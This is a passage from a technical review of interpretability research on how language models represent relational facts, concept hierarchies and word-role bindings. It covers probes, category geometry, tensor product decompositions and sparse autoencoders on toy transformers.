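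Hernandez and colleagues found that faithfulness was low when they applied the method to the subject's embedding, before any layer had processed it. A linear lookup from the word itself therefore can't explain the results, and the early layers must add information that the later ones depend on. In "The capital of France is", the vector at "France" could already reflect the word "capital", so the researchers also tested the maps on vectors from prompts that contained only the subject. The maps did about equally well on these vectors, which means the model adds the information even when the prompt doesn't mention a relation.

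Held-out subjects are a stronger test of a trained probe, because it can't have memorized their answers. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one affine probe per relation in five language models. Each probe was trained to predict the output embedding of the answer's first token from the subject's vector. The model compares this embedding with its final state to score the token. On T-REx, a dataset built from Wikipedia, the probes ranked the correct token first for 53–55% of held-out subjects in three models. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 14–18%. Accuracy was highest about three quarters of the way through the network, which fits the idea that successive layers add facts to the subject's vector.

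Ravfogel and colleagues attribute this success to more data per relation and a better training objective. They contrast it with an earlier lack of evidence that output embeddings are linearly encoded. However, Hernandez and colleagues built their maps to reproduce the last hidden state, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

They also have a theory of what the probes read. In their construction, a subject's vector is a sum with one term per relation, so France would be

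A_capital·Paris + A_currency·euro + A_language·French

This is additive matrix binding with relations as the roles. A small MLP then selects the term that answers the question. They prove that a one-layer transformer can store R relations for N subjects this way, using a number of dimensions proportional to R·log N.

In one-layer transformers trained on random facts about 4,096 subjects, linear probes recovered the answers almost perfectly from the subjects' embeddings. In a control, the embeddings were frozen at random values, so the model could store the facts only in its other weights. It could still learn the facts with more dimensions, but the accuracy of probes on the embeddings fell to chance. At least in this setting, the probes can distinguish facts stored in the embeddings from facts stored in the other weights.

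The probes on real language models are less conclusive. A French-sounding name is a clue to a person's native language and country of birth, and a probe could learn this from other people with French names. Testing on held-out subjects rules out memorisation, and comparing with the most common answer rules out constant guessing, but neither rules out this shortcut. A better test would use people whose names suggest the wrong country.

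### Changing one fact or the whole subject

The causal edits show that the model uses the directions the map identifies, but not that those directions encode the capital separately from other facts. An edit that changes the model's answer for France's capital to Tokyo may work by making the vector for France resemble the vector for Japan. The edits matched the results of replacing the whole vector, which would also change other facts about the subject. Hernandez and colleagues checked that the edited model still wrote fluent text, but did not measure whether its answers about other relations stayed the same.

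Ravfogel and colleagues did measure this in their one-layer transformers. They used each relation's probe to compute the smallest edit that would change one answer, and then queried every relation. With enough dimensions, the targeted answer usually changed as intended and the others stayed the same. The researchers also froze the MLP and gave the subjects new embeddings that encoded a different random set of facts. The MLP still retrieved a substantial share of those facts.

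The errors of transformers with too few dimensions are consistent with the same account. With 16 relations and 48 dimensions, 84% of the wrong answers were the right answer for the same subject under a different relation, compared with 0.4% expected by chance. The model had evidently retrieved the subject's facts but selected the wrong one.

In a pretrained model, the equivalent test would be to edit the vector for "France" until the model gives Tokyo as the capital, and then ask for the currency. If the model still answers the euro, the capital has its own component in the vector. If it answers the yen, the edit has replaced France with Japan.

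## Are broader and narrower concepts arranged in a regular geometry?

Categories nest in chains: a duck is a bird, a bird is an animal, and an animal is an organism. What is true of all animals is true of ducks, so it would be efficient for the vector for "duck" to contain a component for "bird", and for that component to contain one for "animal". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) makes this idea precise. It claims that every category has a vector, and that narrowing the category adds a component perpendicular to the broader category's vector. It also claims that sibling categories, such as mammals, birds and fish, lie at the corners of a simplex (a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four, and so on).

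### What makes a vector stand for a category

The theory concerns the model's last step, where the probability of a token y is proportional to exp(ℓ · g(y)). Here ℓ is the final vector and g(y) is the token's output embedding, or unembedding vector. Adding a vector v to ℓ therefore changes the token's score by v · g(y).

Park and colleagues define a category as the set of tokens that belong to it, so the set for mammals includes "dog" and "Tiger". One category is narrower than another if its set is a subset of the other's. A vector represents "animal" if adding it to ℓ makes animal words more likely without changing their probabilities relative to each other or affecting unrelated properties, such as the language of the output. A vector that also favoured dogs over robins would partly represent "mammal".

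This means that the vector must have the same inner product with every animal word. With a suitable choice of origin, its inner product with every other word is 0. Park and colleagues use this to give the vector a definite length, scaling it so that

v_animal · g(y) = ‖v_animal‖² if y is an animal word, and 0 if it isn't.

Here is an example in three dimensions, in a world where all animals are mammals or birds:

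- animal: (1, 0, 0)
- mammal: (1, 1, 0)
- bird: (1, −1, 0)
- plant: (0, 0, 1)

Suppose that every mammal word has the vector (1, 1, 0), every bird word (1, −1, 0) and every plant word (0, 0, 1). The animal vector, (1, 0, 0), then has an inner product of 1 with both kinds of animal word and 0 with plant words, as required. The step from animal to mammal, (0, 1, 0), is perpendicular to animal. The difference between mammal and bird, (0, 2, 0), is perpendicular to animal and to the difference between animal and plant, (1, 0, −1). Park and colleagues prove that these relations hold whenever vectors of this kind exist, and that successive steps down a chain are perpendicular to each other.

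In this example, mammal and bird are the ends of a line segment, and animal is its midpoint. Adding fish would turn the segment into a triangle, which requires one more dimension.

### The test on WordNet

WordNet is a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and places narrower concepts under broader ones. Park and colleagues used the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google. They first whitened the unembedding vectors, which means subtracting the average vector and rescaling so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. Some such choice is necessary because transforming ℓ and g together can change the angles between words without changing the model's probabilities.

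They then estimated each category's vector with a form of linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the category's words score high and vary little. They used 70% of each category's words for the estimate and held out the rest for testing. If the theory is right, v · g(y)/‖v‖² should be about 1 for the held-out words and about 0 for random words. The averages were close to these values. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0, so the result depends on what the words mean. The findings for LLaMA-3-8B were largely the same.

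Park and colleagues also intervened on ℓ by adding v, the difference between the vectors for two broad categories. This changed the scores of words in one category relative to the other, but had little effect on the relative scores of their subcategories. The change in the relative score of two words is v · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)) for any prompt, so it can be calculated from the unembedding matrix without running the model. The intervention is therefore another measurement of the same geometry, and doesn't test whether earlier layers use it.

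### Would random vectors do the same?

An online essay, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argues that almost any set of vectors would show this pattern. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.022 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. Whitening tends to spread the words out further. The essay reports similar orthogonality and similar simplices when Park and colleagues' code is run on categories of emotion, on five nonsense categories of unrelated words, and on an untrained unembedding matrix.

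The objection is right about the simplices, because any three points that aren't on a line form a triangle, and in 2,048 dimensions a handful of category vectors will nearly always form a simplex. The test with held-out words is more informative because it checks whether words not used in the estimate gather near the right corner.

It is less successful against orthogonality, because the theory predicts that the difference between "animal" and "mammal" is perpendicular to "animal", not that the two vectors are perpendicular to each other. In the example above, they are at 45 degrees. Random vectors fail this test because in high dimensions they are nearly perpendicular and about equally long, so the cosine between either vector and their difference is about 0.71 in size instead of 0.

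In a reply to the essay, Park makes this point with the essay's own word lists. The cosine was 0.22 between sadness and joy, and 0.68 between sadness and the difference between the two. The essay had apparently plotted the emotion words against sadness and the category of all emotions, without estimating a vector for joy. Park also paired WordNet categories with random parents, and the cosines moved away from 0.

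A better version of the objection rests on nesting. If the parent is the average of any N perpendicular unit vectors, and the child is the average of any n of them, then the inner product of parent and child is 1/N. The parent's squared length is also 1/N, so the step from parent to child is exactly perpendicular to the parent. This holds whatever words the vectors represent. The essay gives a similar example with a made-up category, "blegg", but it sums the vectors instead of averaging them, so the parent's inner product with the step is −2 instead of 0.

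Park found this effect in practice: the steps were still perpendicular after the unembedding vectors were shuffled. With shuffled vectors, a child category might in effect consist of "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent of those three plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". Park then split the words used for the estimates, so that a parent's training words no longer included all of its child's. After this split, the steps stayed perpendicular only for the real vectors.

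That control answers the objection for trained unembedding vectors. Different words from the same category must share a component, because otherwise the real vectors would have behaved like the shuffled ones. The control does not show why they share it.

### What word counts predict

Animal words also tend to appear near other animal words. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, argue that this is enough to produce the geometry. For words i and j they define

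Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the two words occur close together and Pᵢ is the probability of word i. The value is 0 if they occur together as often as chance predicts. Word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word from the words around it, produces vectors whose inner products approximate M.

Nava and Wyart assume that Mᵢⱼ depends only on the number of links between the two words in the WordNet tree and falls as that number grows. For example, take two mammals, "dog" and "cat", and two birds, "robin" and "owl". Suppose M is 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for two different words of the same class and 0.2 for a mammal and a bird. This matrix has the following eigenvectors, which are the main directions along which the word vectors vary:

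| dog | cat | robin | owl | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is common to all four words, the next separates mammals from birds, and those with the smallest eigenvalues separate individual species. Nava and Wyart prove that regular trees generally follow this pattern. Swapping the two branches below any node leaves all the distances in the tree unchanged, so the eigenvectors can be chosen to match the splits one by one. Words on the same side of a split are closer together than words on opposite sides, and broader splits have larger eigenvalues because they involve more of the tree.

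To test the assumption, they kept only the WordNet nouns in English Wikipedia and counted how often pairs of them occurred within 16 words of each other. On average, M fell roughly exponentially with distance in the tree. They then built word2vec-style vectors from the counts and sampled 15-word trees from WordNet, in which each word above the bottom level has two narrower words directly below it. The leading directions of both the count-based vectors and Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors matched the predicted directions substantially better than when the words were shuffled.

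Nava and Wyart also repeated Park and colleagues' test on vectors constructed from the fitted exponential curve alone. The steps from parent to child were again nearly perpendicular to the parent, but not when the parents were random. Nesting may contribute to this result. Each category's vector came from a separate random 70% of its words, so about 70% of the words used for a child's vector were also used for its parent's. Random parents don't control for that overlap. The comparison of leading directions doesn't have this problem, because it uses the vectors of single words.

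If co-occurrence counts alone can produce the pattern, finding it in a language model is poor evidence that the model has a mechanism for handling hierarchies. Nava and Wyart also conclude that the arrangement may be useful to the model but is not driven by its use, which they haven't shown. Their theory covers word2vec, not the training of transformers, and showing that counts can produce the arrangement doesn't show that they do so in transformers. They also left out words with no clearly preferred sense, for which context matters most. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) reports that the arrangement of concepts shared by different models can't be reduced to co-occurrence, but it didn't study hierarchies.

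### Hierarchies in the middle layers

The unembedding matrix has one vector per token, so it has none for "Babe Ruth", a name that takes several tokens, and it can't show what happens earlier in the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) addresses both limits with a method called linear hierarchical encoding. The method starts from the averaged Jacobian maps of Hernandez and colleagues, but fits a separate map for each domain and each level, such as one for the step from city to country and another for the step from country to region.

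To find a direction for "part of Japan", they run the map backwards. If o is the vector for "Japan" in a later layer, they compute

W†(o − b)

where W† is a low-rank approximate inverse of the map's matrix and b is its offset. They average this over the training or test items that share the parent and scale the result to length one. A city then belongs to whichever country's direction has the largest inner product with the city's vector. Since the backward map also works for parents outside the training set, the researchers could fit it on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and test it on Asia and Africa.

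They tested whether the model uses these directions by editing prompts such as "Paris is part of". At the last token of "Paris", they subtracted the direction for France and added the one for Germany in every layer. The edit counted as a success if Germany became more probable than France. The table compares the results for Llama 3.1 8B with those of a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. It covers only items the model had classified correctly in a multiple-choice test.

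| Domain | Accuracy | Accuracy of classifier | Successful edits | Successful edits with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Persons | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

The accuracies are averages over levels, and the top levels have at most six possible parents, so guessing would be fairly accurate there. The edits are stronger evidence, but they don't work in every model. In Qwen3 14B, on a set of items that all four tested models knew, the accuracy for organisms was 0.80, but the success rate of the edits was only 0.12.

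Sakata and colleagues also varied the rank of W†. Accuracy and causal effect were best at ranks of about 150 to 250, in models whose vectors have roughly 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions. This is a small part of the space, but far more than the two to five directions that Dai and colleagues needed for binding indices.

A map fitted to one domain often decoded parents in another, but edits with the same map mostly failed in the second domain, and for some pairs of domains they almost never succeeded. The decoding may therefore rely on something general, such as a resemblance between the vectors of children and parents, while the directions that affect the model's answer may be specific to places, people or organisms. These results give no evidence of a single direction or subspace for inclusion in general.

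Sakata and colleagues nevertheless conclude that hierarchies have a similar shape in every domain. Their measure of the difference in shape between two sets of points averaged 1.88 for pairs of hierarchical domains, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text. But some of this gap could come from how the points were processed, since those for the hierarchies were averaged outputs of the backward maps and those for the nouns were raw activations.

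### From a map of kinds to "is a kind of"

Vectors can reflect the structure of a hierarchy without representing which concepts include which. For example, Nava and Wyart's score depends only on distance in the tree. "Bird" is two links from both "fish" and "organism", so the two pairs get the same score, even though a bird is an organism and not a fish. The score is also symmetric, so it can't show which of two concepts is broader.

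Park and colleagues' geometry does contain information about which of two categories includes the other. In the example, the inner product of the animal and mammal vectors is 1, which equals the squared length of the animal vector but not that of the mammal vector, which is 2. Comparing these values could therefore identify animal as the broader category. But the evidence for this geometry comes from the unembedding matrix, and no layer follows it that could make the comparison. The category vectors are also estimated from dozens of words, so the vector for the category "animal" isn't the vector of the token "animal".

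The edits in the middle layers come closer to showing that the model relies on inclusion, because they change how it completes a statement of inclusion. They show that the model uses information about a thing's parent. As with the edits to countries and capitals, it is unclear whether they change one fact or make Paris resemble a German city in general. The success rate also measures only whether the immediate parent changes. If the model relied on inclusion, moving Paris to Japan would also move it to Asia, while moving it to Germany would leave it in Europe.

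The decoded levels don't always agree with each other either. For the Chinese city of Leping, the maps gave India as the country and Eastern Asia as the region. This inconsistency may come from the method, which decodes each level with a separate map and doesn't require the answers to agree.

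## Can a sentence vector be split into words and the roles they play?

Models sometimes have to fit a whole sentence into one vector. Embedding models, which people use to search and compare texts, output a single vector per text. In ordinary language models, the vector at the final period holds much of the information in the sentence before it. A vector that recorded only which words appear couldn't distinguish "The actor will see the chef" from "The chef will see the actor".

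The vector could be the sum of one part for "actor" as the subject, one for "see" as the verb and one for "chef" as the object. If so, a researcher should be able to build the vector from the words and their roles without running the model.

### Building the vector without the model

In 2018, McCoy and colleagues introduced the tensor product decomposition network to test this idea. Researchers first choose a role scheme, a rule that assigns each item a role, such as its position in the sequence. The network then learns vectors for the items and roles, along with a linear map that compresses their tensor product representation. It is trained to match the vectors of the model under study as closely as possible. To score the fit, researchers pass the network's vectors to the model's own decoder and count how often the decoder still produces the right output.

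They first studied recurrent networks that store up to six digits in one vector and then repeat them. For networks that read from left to right, this substitution accuracy was above 0.99 when a digit's role combined its positions counted from both ends. It was 0.87 when positions were counted only from the left and 0.11 when counted only from the right. For networks that combined the digits along a tree, only roles based on tree positions worked. No role scheme worked for networks that read in both directions. These failures make the successes more informative, since a sum with arbitrary roles evidently can't fit every vector.

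For four encoders of natural sentences, by contrast, a scheme that gives every word the same role, which reduces the sum to a bag of words, did nearly as well as the other schemes. Roles mattered mainly when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For SPINN, an encoder that processes sentences as trees, a classifier gave the same answer for the real and constructed vectors in 76% of cases with tree roles and 58% with a bag of words. On three other tasks, such as rating film reviews, roles made little difference.

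### Six models and one sentence template

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, applied the method to transformers. Their sentences all have the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs, which makes 29,645 combinations. They used the outputs of three embedding models and the last-layer vectors at the period in three language models. For sentences, they tried only one role scheme, with the roles subject, verb and object. The constructed vector for the example is

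h ≈ W·vec(E) + b, with E = f_actor r_subjectᵀ + f_see r_verbᵀ + f_chef r_objectᵀ

where each f is a word's vector, each r is a role's vector, and vec writes the table E out as one long vector. The offset b can absorb "the" and "will", which never change.

On test sentences, the sum explained 90–94% of the variance in the embedding models and 64–74% in the language models. The three words determine the whole sentence, so the remaining variance must come from how the words combine or from imperfect training. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fit is worse in the language models because their period vectors were not trained to represent sentences.

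If a sentence vector is a sum of vectors for words in their roles, replacing "doctor" with "lawyer" as the subject should also shift it by the same amount and in the same direction, whatever the verb and object are. In the embedding model ModernBERT, such shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.89.

The good fit doesn't show that "actor" has related vectors as subject and as object. The word vectors have 128 or 256 dimensions and there are only 82 words, so W could assign an unrelated vector to each of the 159 combinations of a word and a role. Zhang and McCoy therefore trained new decomposition networks on sentences that never used seven of the nouns as subjects or seven others as objects. The average R² (the share of variance explained) was 0.95 on sentences with the missing combinations, compared with 0.97 on other test sentences. The network could therefore predict the vector for "professor"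 as a subject partly from "professor" as an object, which requires a systematic relation between the two. For sentences, they ran this test only on the embedding models.

### From the sum to a latent

If a sentence vector is such a sum, an SAE latent for "actor as subject" follows in three steps:

1. Undo the linear map, which gives vec(E) ≈ W⁺(h − b), where W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W.
2. Multiply E by a vector u_subject whose inner product is 1 with the subject's role vector and 0 with the other two. This removes the verb and the object and leaves the vector of whichever word is the subject.
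3. Take the inner product of the result with f_actor.

Each step is linear in h apart from a constant, so together they amount to

s = d·h + c, with d = (W⁺)ᵀ(u_subject ⊗ f_actor) and c = −d·b

Applying a ReLU to s gives the usual formula for an SAE latent. Zhang and McCoy built one latent for each of the 159 combinations and used an approximate inverse of the encoder as the decoder.

Like any other latent, the latent for "actor as subject" receives one vector and outputs one number. It represents a relation because its value depends on the actor's role in the sentence. Suppose the word vectors are f_actor = (1, 0) and f_chef = (0.6, 0.8). The latent has the value 1 for "The actor will see the chef" and 0.6 for "The chef will see the actor", although both sentences contain the same words. The second value is above 0 because the vectors for "actor" and "chef" are similar.

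The latent doesn't specify which verb the actor is the subject of, though this is clear when the sentence has only one verb. In "The actor sees the chef and the pilot helps the nurse", latents for two subjects, two verbs and two objects wouldn't show who helps whom. Summed pairs have the same ambiguity, and avoiding it requires narrower roles, such as "subject of the first clause".

The same derivation yields a linear probe for the subject if the third step compares the extracted vector with every noun. Without further training, this probe identified the subject in 100% of test sentences for EmbeddingGemma and 90% for ModernBERT. If the vectors contained only a bag of words, the probe would do no better than chance at choosing between the two nouns. These embeddings therefore encode who sees whom, at least in sentences of this form.

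### Latents with and without supervision

The derivation shows that such latents can exist, but not that an SAE would learn them. Zhang and McCoy compared their constructed SAEs with two kinds of trained SAE. A top-k SAE keeps only the k most active latents for each input and is trained without labels. A supervised SAE has one latent for each combination, and an additional loss term trains it to activate the three latents that match the sentence.

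They measured reconstruction by R² and also scored what they call feature quality, the probability that a latent is more active on a random sentence that contains its combination than on one that doesn't, so 50% is chance. A latent in a top-k SAE has no assigned meaning, so they gave it the combination it matched best on the training sentences, then scored it on the test sentences. Each cell below gives R² followed by feature quality.

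| Model | Top-k SAE | Supervised SAE | Constructed SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.98, 72.5% | 0.97, 100.0% | 0.93, 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.99, 92.6% | 0.99, 97.3% | 0.97, 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.98, 80.8% | 0.96, 99.4% | 0.92, 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97, 94.1% | 1.00, 99.8% | 0.99, 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.98, 94.0% | 0.99, 99.9% | 0.98, 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99, 97.9% | 0.99, 99.5% | 0.98, 99.9% |

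The top-k SAEs are the real test of whether echo features, with separate latents for "actor as subject" and "actor as object", emerge without labels. The feature quality metric hardly depends on the role, so their encouraging scores are weak evidence that the latents separate the two. A latent that responds equally to "actor" in either role would still score about 99.4% as a latent for "actor as subject", because only one in 77 of the sentences without an actor as the subject has an actor as the object. A better test would compare each latent's activation before and after swapping the two nouns in a sentence.

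The average is also over latents, so it doesn't show how many of the 159 combinations have a latent. For the language models, Zhang and McCoy chose the top-k SAEs with the best feature quality on validation sentences, which may partly explain the higher scores. The chosen SAEs also use more latents than the three combinations in a sentence, with k set to 8 or 32 for the embedding models and 64 or 128 for the language models.

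The high R² of the SAEs also does not show that the vectors are sums of three parts. In Qwen3-8B, the constructed SAE reached 0.99, but the sum of word-role vectors it was built from reached only 0.71. The sum predicts the vector from the words alone, whereas the SAE takes the vector itself as input and can vary the strengths of all its latents, so it can also reproduce information that the sum misses.

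### Subject or second word?

In Zhang and McCoy's template, the subject is always the second word and the object is always the last. A latent for "actor as subject" could therefore equally be a latent for "actor as second word".

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) compared roles based on word position with roles based on syntax, using varied sentences such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer". For seven language models, they trained a decoder to reconstruct each sentence from the vector at its period. They then replaced that vector with one from a decomposition network, which builds a vector from words and their roles. Roles based on a word's position from both ends of the sentence worked much better than roles based on its place in the syntax tree, even when the decoder was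 trained to output a parse instead of the sentence. The vector at the period therefore seems to store mainly the order of the words, from which a decoder can recover the grammar.

The decoder can reconstruct sentences more accurately from the constructed vectors than from the real ones. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20B, it reconstructed 96% of sentences from the constructed vectors and 71% from the real ones. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues infer that the model follows the role-filler code only approximately. This result also means that a high substitution accuracy can overstate what the real vector contains, because the decomposition network receives every word and its correct position as input.

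### Ordinary tokens and interventions

The period is a special case because many other tokens come before the sentence is complete. In a second experiment, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS-20B's vectors for the input at every layer, except those for wording shared by every prompt. The model had to solve six kinds of task, including arithmetic, predicting the output of short programs and turning active sentences into passive ones.

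Under the best scheme, each token's vector contains all the tokens so far, each marked with both its own role in the task and the current token's role, for example "subject noun, as seen from the object's adjective". With vectors built this way, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original on every task. Schemes in which a token's vector contains only that token did worse, as did schemes with roles based on position. Grammatical roles may therefore matter more at ordinary tokens than at the period.

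The experimenters also edited individual parts of the sum. For example, in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vectors for "polite" as the object's adjective and added those for "polite" as the subject's adjective. If the model uses this code, it should respond as if the economists were polite. Such edits succeeded 98% of the time when the task was to change the sentence's tense, and 90% of the time on average across 31 kinds of edit on the six tasks. This is good evidence that the model uses the roles. In further tests, edits that followed word order but ignored the sentence's structure mostly failed.

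Editing only the vectors at the affected words still worked almost as well for replacing one word with another, but it worked much less often for changing a word's role. The model evidently spreads information about roles over many tokens. An SAE that reads one token at a time could have a latent for each part of this information, but changing any one of those latents might have little effect on the output.

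Zhang and McCoy's own intervention is less informative about roles. They gave language models prompts such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "actor". Copying in activations from a prompt about a linguist, known as patching, can change the answer to "linguist". Instead of running the model on both prompts, Zhang and McCoy used the decomposition network to calculate the difference between their activations. The effects across layers and tokens correlated with those of ordinary patching at r > 0.999. But patching worked at the subject's own token in early layers and at the last token in late layers. Neither case requires a vector that binds several words to their roles, because exchanging the words is enough at the subject's token, and the model is about to output the answer at the last token.

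### From templates to free text

All the transformer experiments here use artificial inputs and roles the researchers chose in advance. Free text contains fragments, idioms and long sentences, and no agreed list of roles covers them all. In the 2018 results on natural sentences, a bag of words did nearly as well as any other scheme. This is a reason for caution, although those encoders were much older and weaker.

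The number of possible word-role combinations is also a difficulty for an SAE. Zhang and McCoy trained theirs on about 24,000 sentences in which only three words vary, so there was little to learn except words in roles. Even then, they had to reinitialise inactive latents repeatedly to obtain ones such as "doctor as subject". A vocabulary of 50,000 words and 20 roles would give a million combinations, most of them rare, and the SAE's limited number of latents would also have to represent topic, style and everything else that varies between texts.

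A model with a systematic code doesn't need to store each combination of word and role separately. When McCoy, Soulos and colleagues left some combinations out of the decomposition network's training, the network could still construct usable vectors for them in all seven language models. A standard SAE learns each latent's direction separately, so even if it has latents for "chef as subject", "chef as object" and "actor as object", it can't derive one for "actor as subject" from them.

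## What do sparse autoencoders recover when the relational code is known?

If an SAE trained on a language model has no latent for a relation, either the SAE missed the relation or the model doesn't represent it at that point in the network, and it is usually hard to tell which. In a toy model, researchers can first work out how relations are encoded and then check what an SAE recovers.

### Composed features in two dimensions

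In the online post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) studied almost the smallest possible example. Their data had two sets of two features, which we can think of as two colours and two shapes. Every input combined one colour with one shape, each with a strength between 0 and 1. A small network (not a transformer) compressed the four features into two dimensions, with the two features of each set in opposite directions. In idealised form, red is at (1, 0), green at (−1, 0), circle at (0, 1) and square at (0, −1).

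SAEs trained on the compressed vectors mostly learned latents for combinations, such as "red circle", instead of latents for "red" and "circle". No setting of the learning rate or the sparsity penalty reliably prevented this. An extra penalty on latents with similar directions didn't help either.

The sparsity penalty explains the result, as in the earlier example of "duck on top". Representing a red circle at full strength, (1, 1), requires a total strength of 2 with separate latents but only √2, or about 1.41, with one latent along the diagonal. When the two strengths vary independently, the diagonal latents still have a slightly lower average total, 0.94 compared with 1.

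Commenters on the post objected that this is hardly a failure. The same points can be described with infinitely many pairs of axes, and nothing in the SAE's training data marks colour and shape as the true ones. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, state the general problem. If the activations are y = Az, where z contains the true factors, then for any invertible matrix M

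y = (AM)(M⁻¹z)

so a different dictionary with different factors fits equally well. The data single out one dictionary only if the factors are sparse and occur in sufficiently diverse combinations. In the toy data, each feature is present in half of the inputs, which isn't sparse.

The objection is weaker for a further experiment, in which three quarters of the inputs contained only a colour or only a shape. If the network still used the layout above, the objective would now favour separate latents, with an average total strength of 0.63 compared with 0.77 for the diagonals. More SAEs found the separate features, but others still learned combinations, so training sometimes settled on a worse solution than the objective allowed.

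Anders and colleagues expected the problem to fade as the sets grew. With n features in each set, there are n² combinations but only 2n features, so any one combination becomes rare as n grows. The next toy model partly tests this because it has 1,000 combinations.

### A transformer that looks up facts

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* is listed on the website of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, without a stated track or workshop. Most of the details come from a co-author's write-up, *Investigating Relational Composition*. Three fellows carried out the project as part of a research fellowship, and it was their first full project of this kind.

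They trained a transformer with two attention layers, two heads per layer, no MLPs and vectors of 256 numbers. Each prompt listed five to eight facts and ended with a question. With names from the earlier example, a prompt would include the facts "Alice lives-in Paris," and "Bob lives-in London," and end with "lives-in Bob ?". The correct answer would be "London". The question puts the relation before the entity, so the model can't answer by continuing a sequence it has already seen. After 16 million training samples, it answered every test question correctly.

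The model collects each fact at the comma that follows it. Before the first layer, the vector at the comma contains no information about the fact, and a probe for the answer word (the payload) is right 1.13% of the time, about chance for 100 possible payloads. In the first layer, one head copies the entity and the relation to the comma, and the other copies the payload. Probes identify the entity, the relation and their combination from the first head's output, and the payload from the other head's output, all with 100% accuracy.

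The entity and the relation together serve as an address. To see how the model builds it, the researchers averaged the first head's output for each of the 1,000 pairs of entity E and relation R and fitted

address(E, R) ≈ μ + u_E + v_R

where μ is common to all addresses. The address for Bob's home is thus μ plus a vector for "Bob" plus a vector for "lives in". This formula explained 99.8% of the variance between pairs. If there are 100 entities and 10 relations, it would explain only about 11% for a lookup table that gave each pair an unrelated random vector.

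However, the architecture makes this outcome likely. An attention head outputs a weighted sum with one term per token, and in the first layer each term depends only on that token and its position. A head that gives the entity and the relation roughly constant weights will therefore output an entity term plus a relation term. The model also has no MLP that could multiply the two, so its additive code is poor evidence that a full transformer would learn one.

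In the second layer, the heads compare an address at the question mark, built from the question, with the addresses at the commas. In every test prompt, each head scored the correct comma highest, with an average margin of more than 100 points over the next-highest comma. The model then retrieves the payload from the correct comma.

A patching experiment confirmed that the model uses the addresses. The researchers copied an address that matched the question to the comma of a different fact. With two matching commas, the model did not clearly favor either payload. When they also corrupted the address at the original comma, the model switched to the wrong payload. The score of the wrong payload minus that of the right one rose from −24.46 to +24.49.

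The patch replaced the whole address, so it didn't test whether the model uses the two parts separately. Replacing only the "Bob" component with the "Alice" component at the comma after "Bob lives-in London" should make the model answer "London" when the question is about Alice, provided Alice's own fact is corrupted.

### What counts as recovering the address

The researchers then trained SAEs on the output of the address head and on the residual stream after the first layer. Each SAE had 1,024 latents, with an average of eight active per input. The SAEs explained 99.9% of the variance in the head's output and 99.7% in the residual stream. The model kept its full accuracy when the reconstructions replaced the original activations.

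To find out what individual latents represent, the researchers used the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is precision, the share of a latent's activations in which the target is present, and R is recall, the share of the target's occurrences in which the latent is active. For each target, such as a particular payload, *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* takes the highest F1 of any latent, then averages these scores over targets. In the residual stream, the average was 0.958 for payloads but only 0.195 for joint addresses, although a linear probe identified the address perfectly from the same activations. The paper concludes that the SAEs don't recover the joint address as clean individual features.

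That is true, but a correct dictionary wouldn't do so either. If the model stores an address as a sum of two vectors, the right latents are one for each entity and one for each relation, with none for the pairs. Some arithmetic shows how such a dictionary would score. The write-up gives 1,000 addresses and 100 payloads. If the entities come from the same set of 100 words as the payloads, as the labels E1 and E2 suggest, there must be 10 relations. A perfect latent for "Bob" is active for every fact about Bob, and if all relations are equally common, one in ten of those facts is about where he lives. As a detector of the address "Bob lives in", this latent has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1, so

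F1 = 2(0.1)(1) / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 0.18

The table compares the scores calculated this way for two ideal dictionaries with the reported scores. A dash marks a score missing from the text of the write-up.

| Dictionary | Entity | Relation | Joint address |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for each entity and each relation | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| One latent for each pair | 0.18 | 0.02 | 1 |
| SAE on the address head | 0.585 | 0.778 | – |
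| SAE on the residual stream | – | – | 0.195 |

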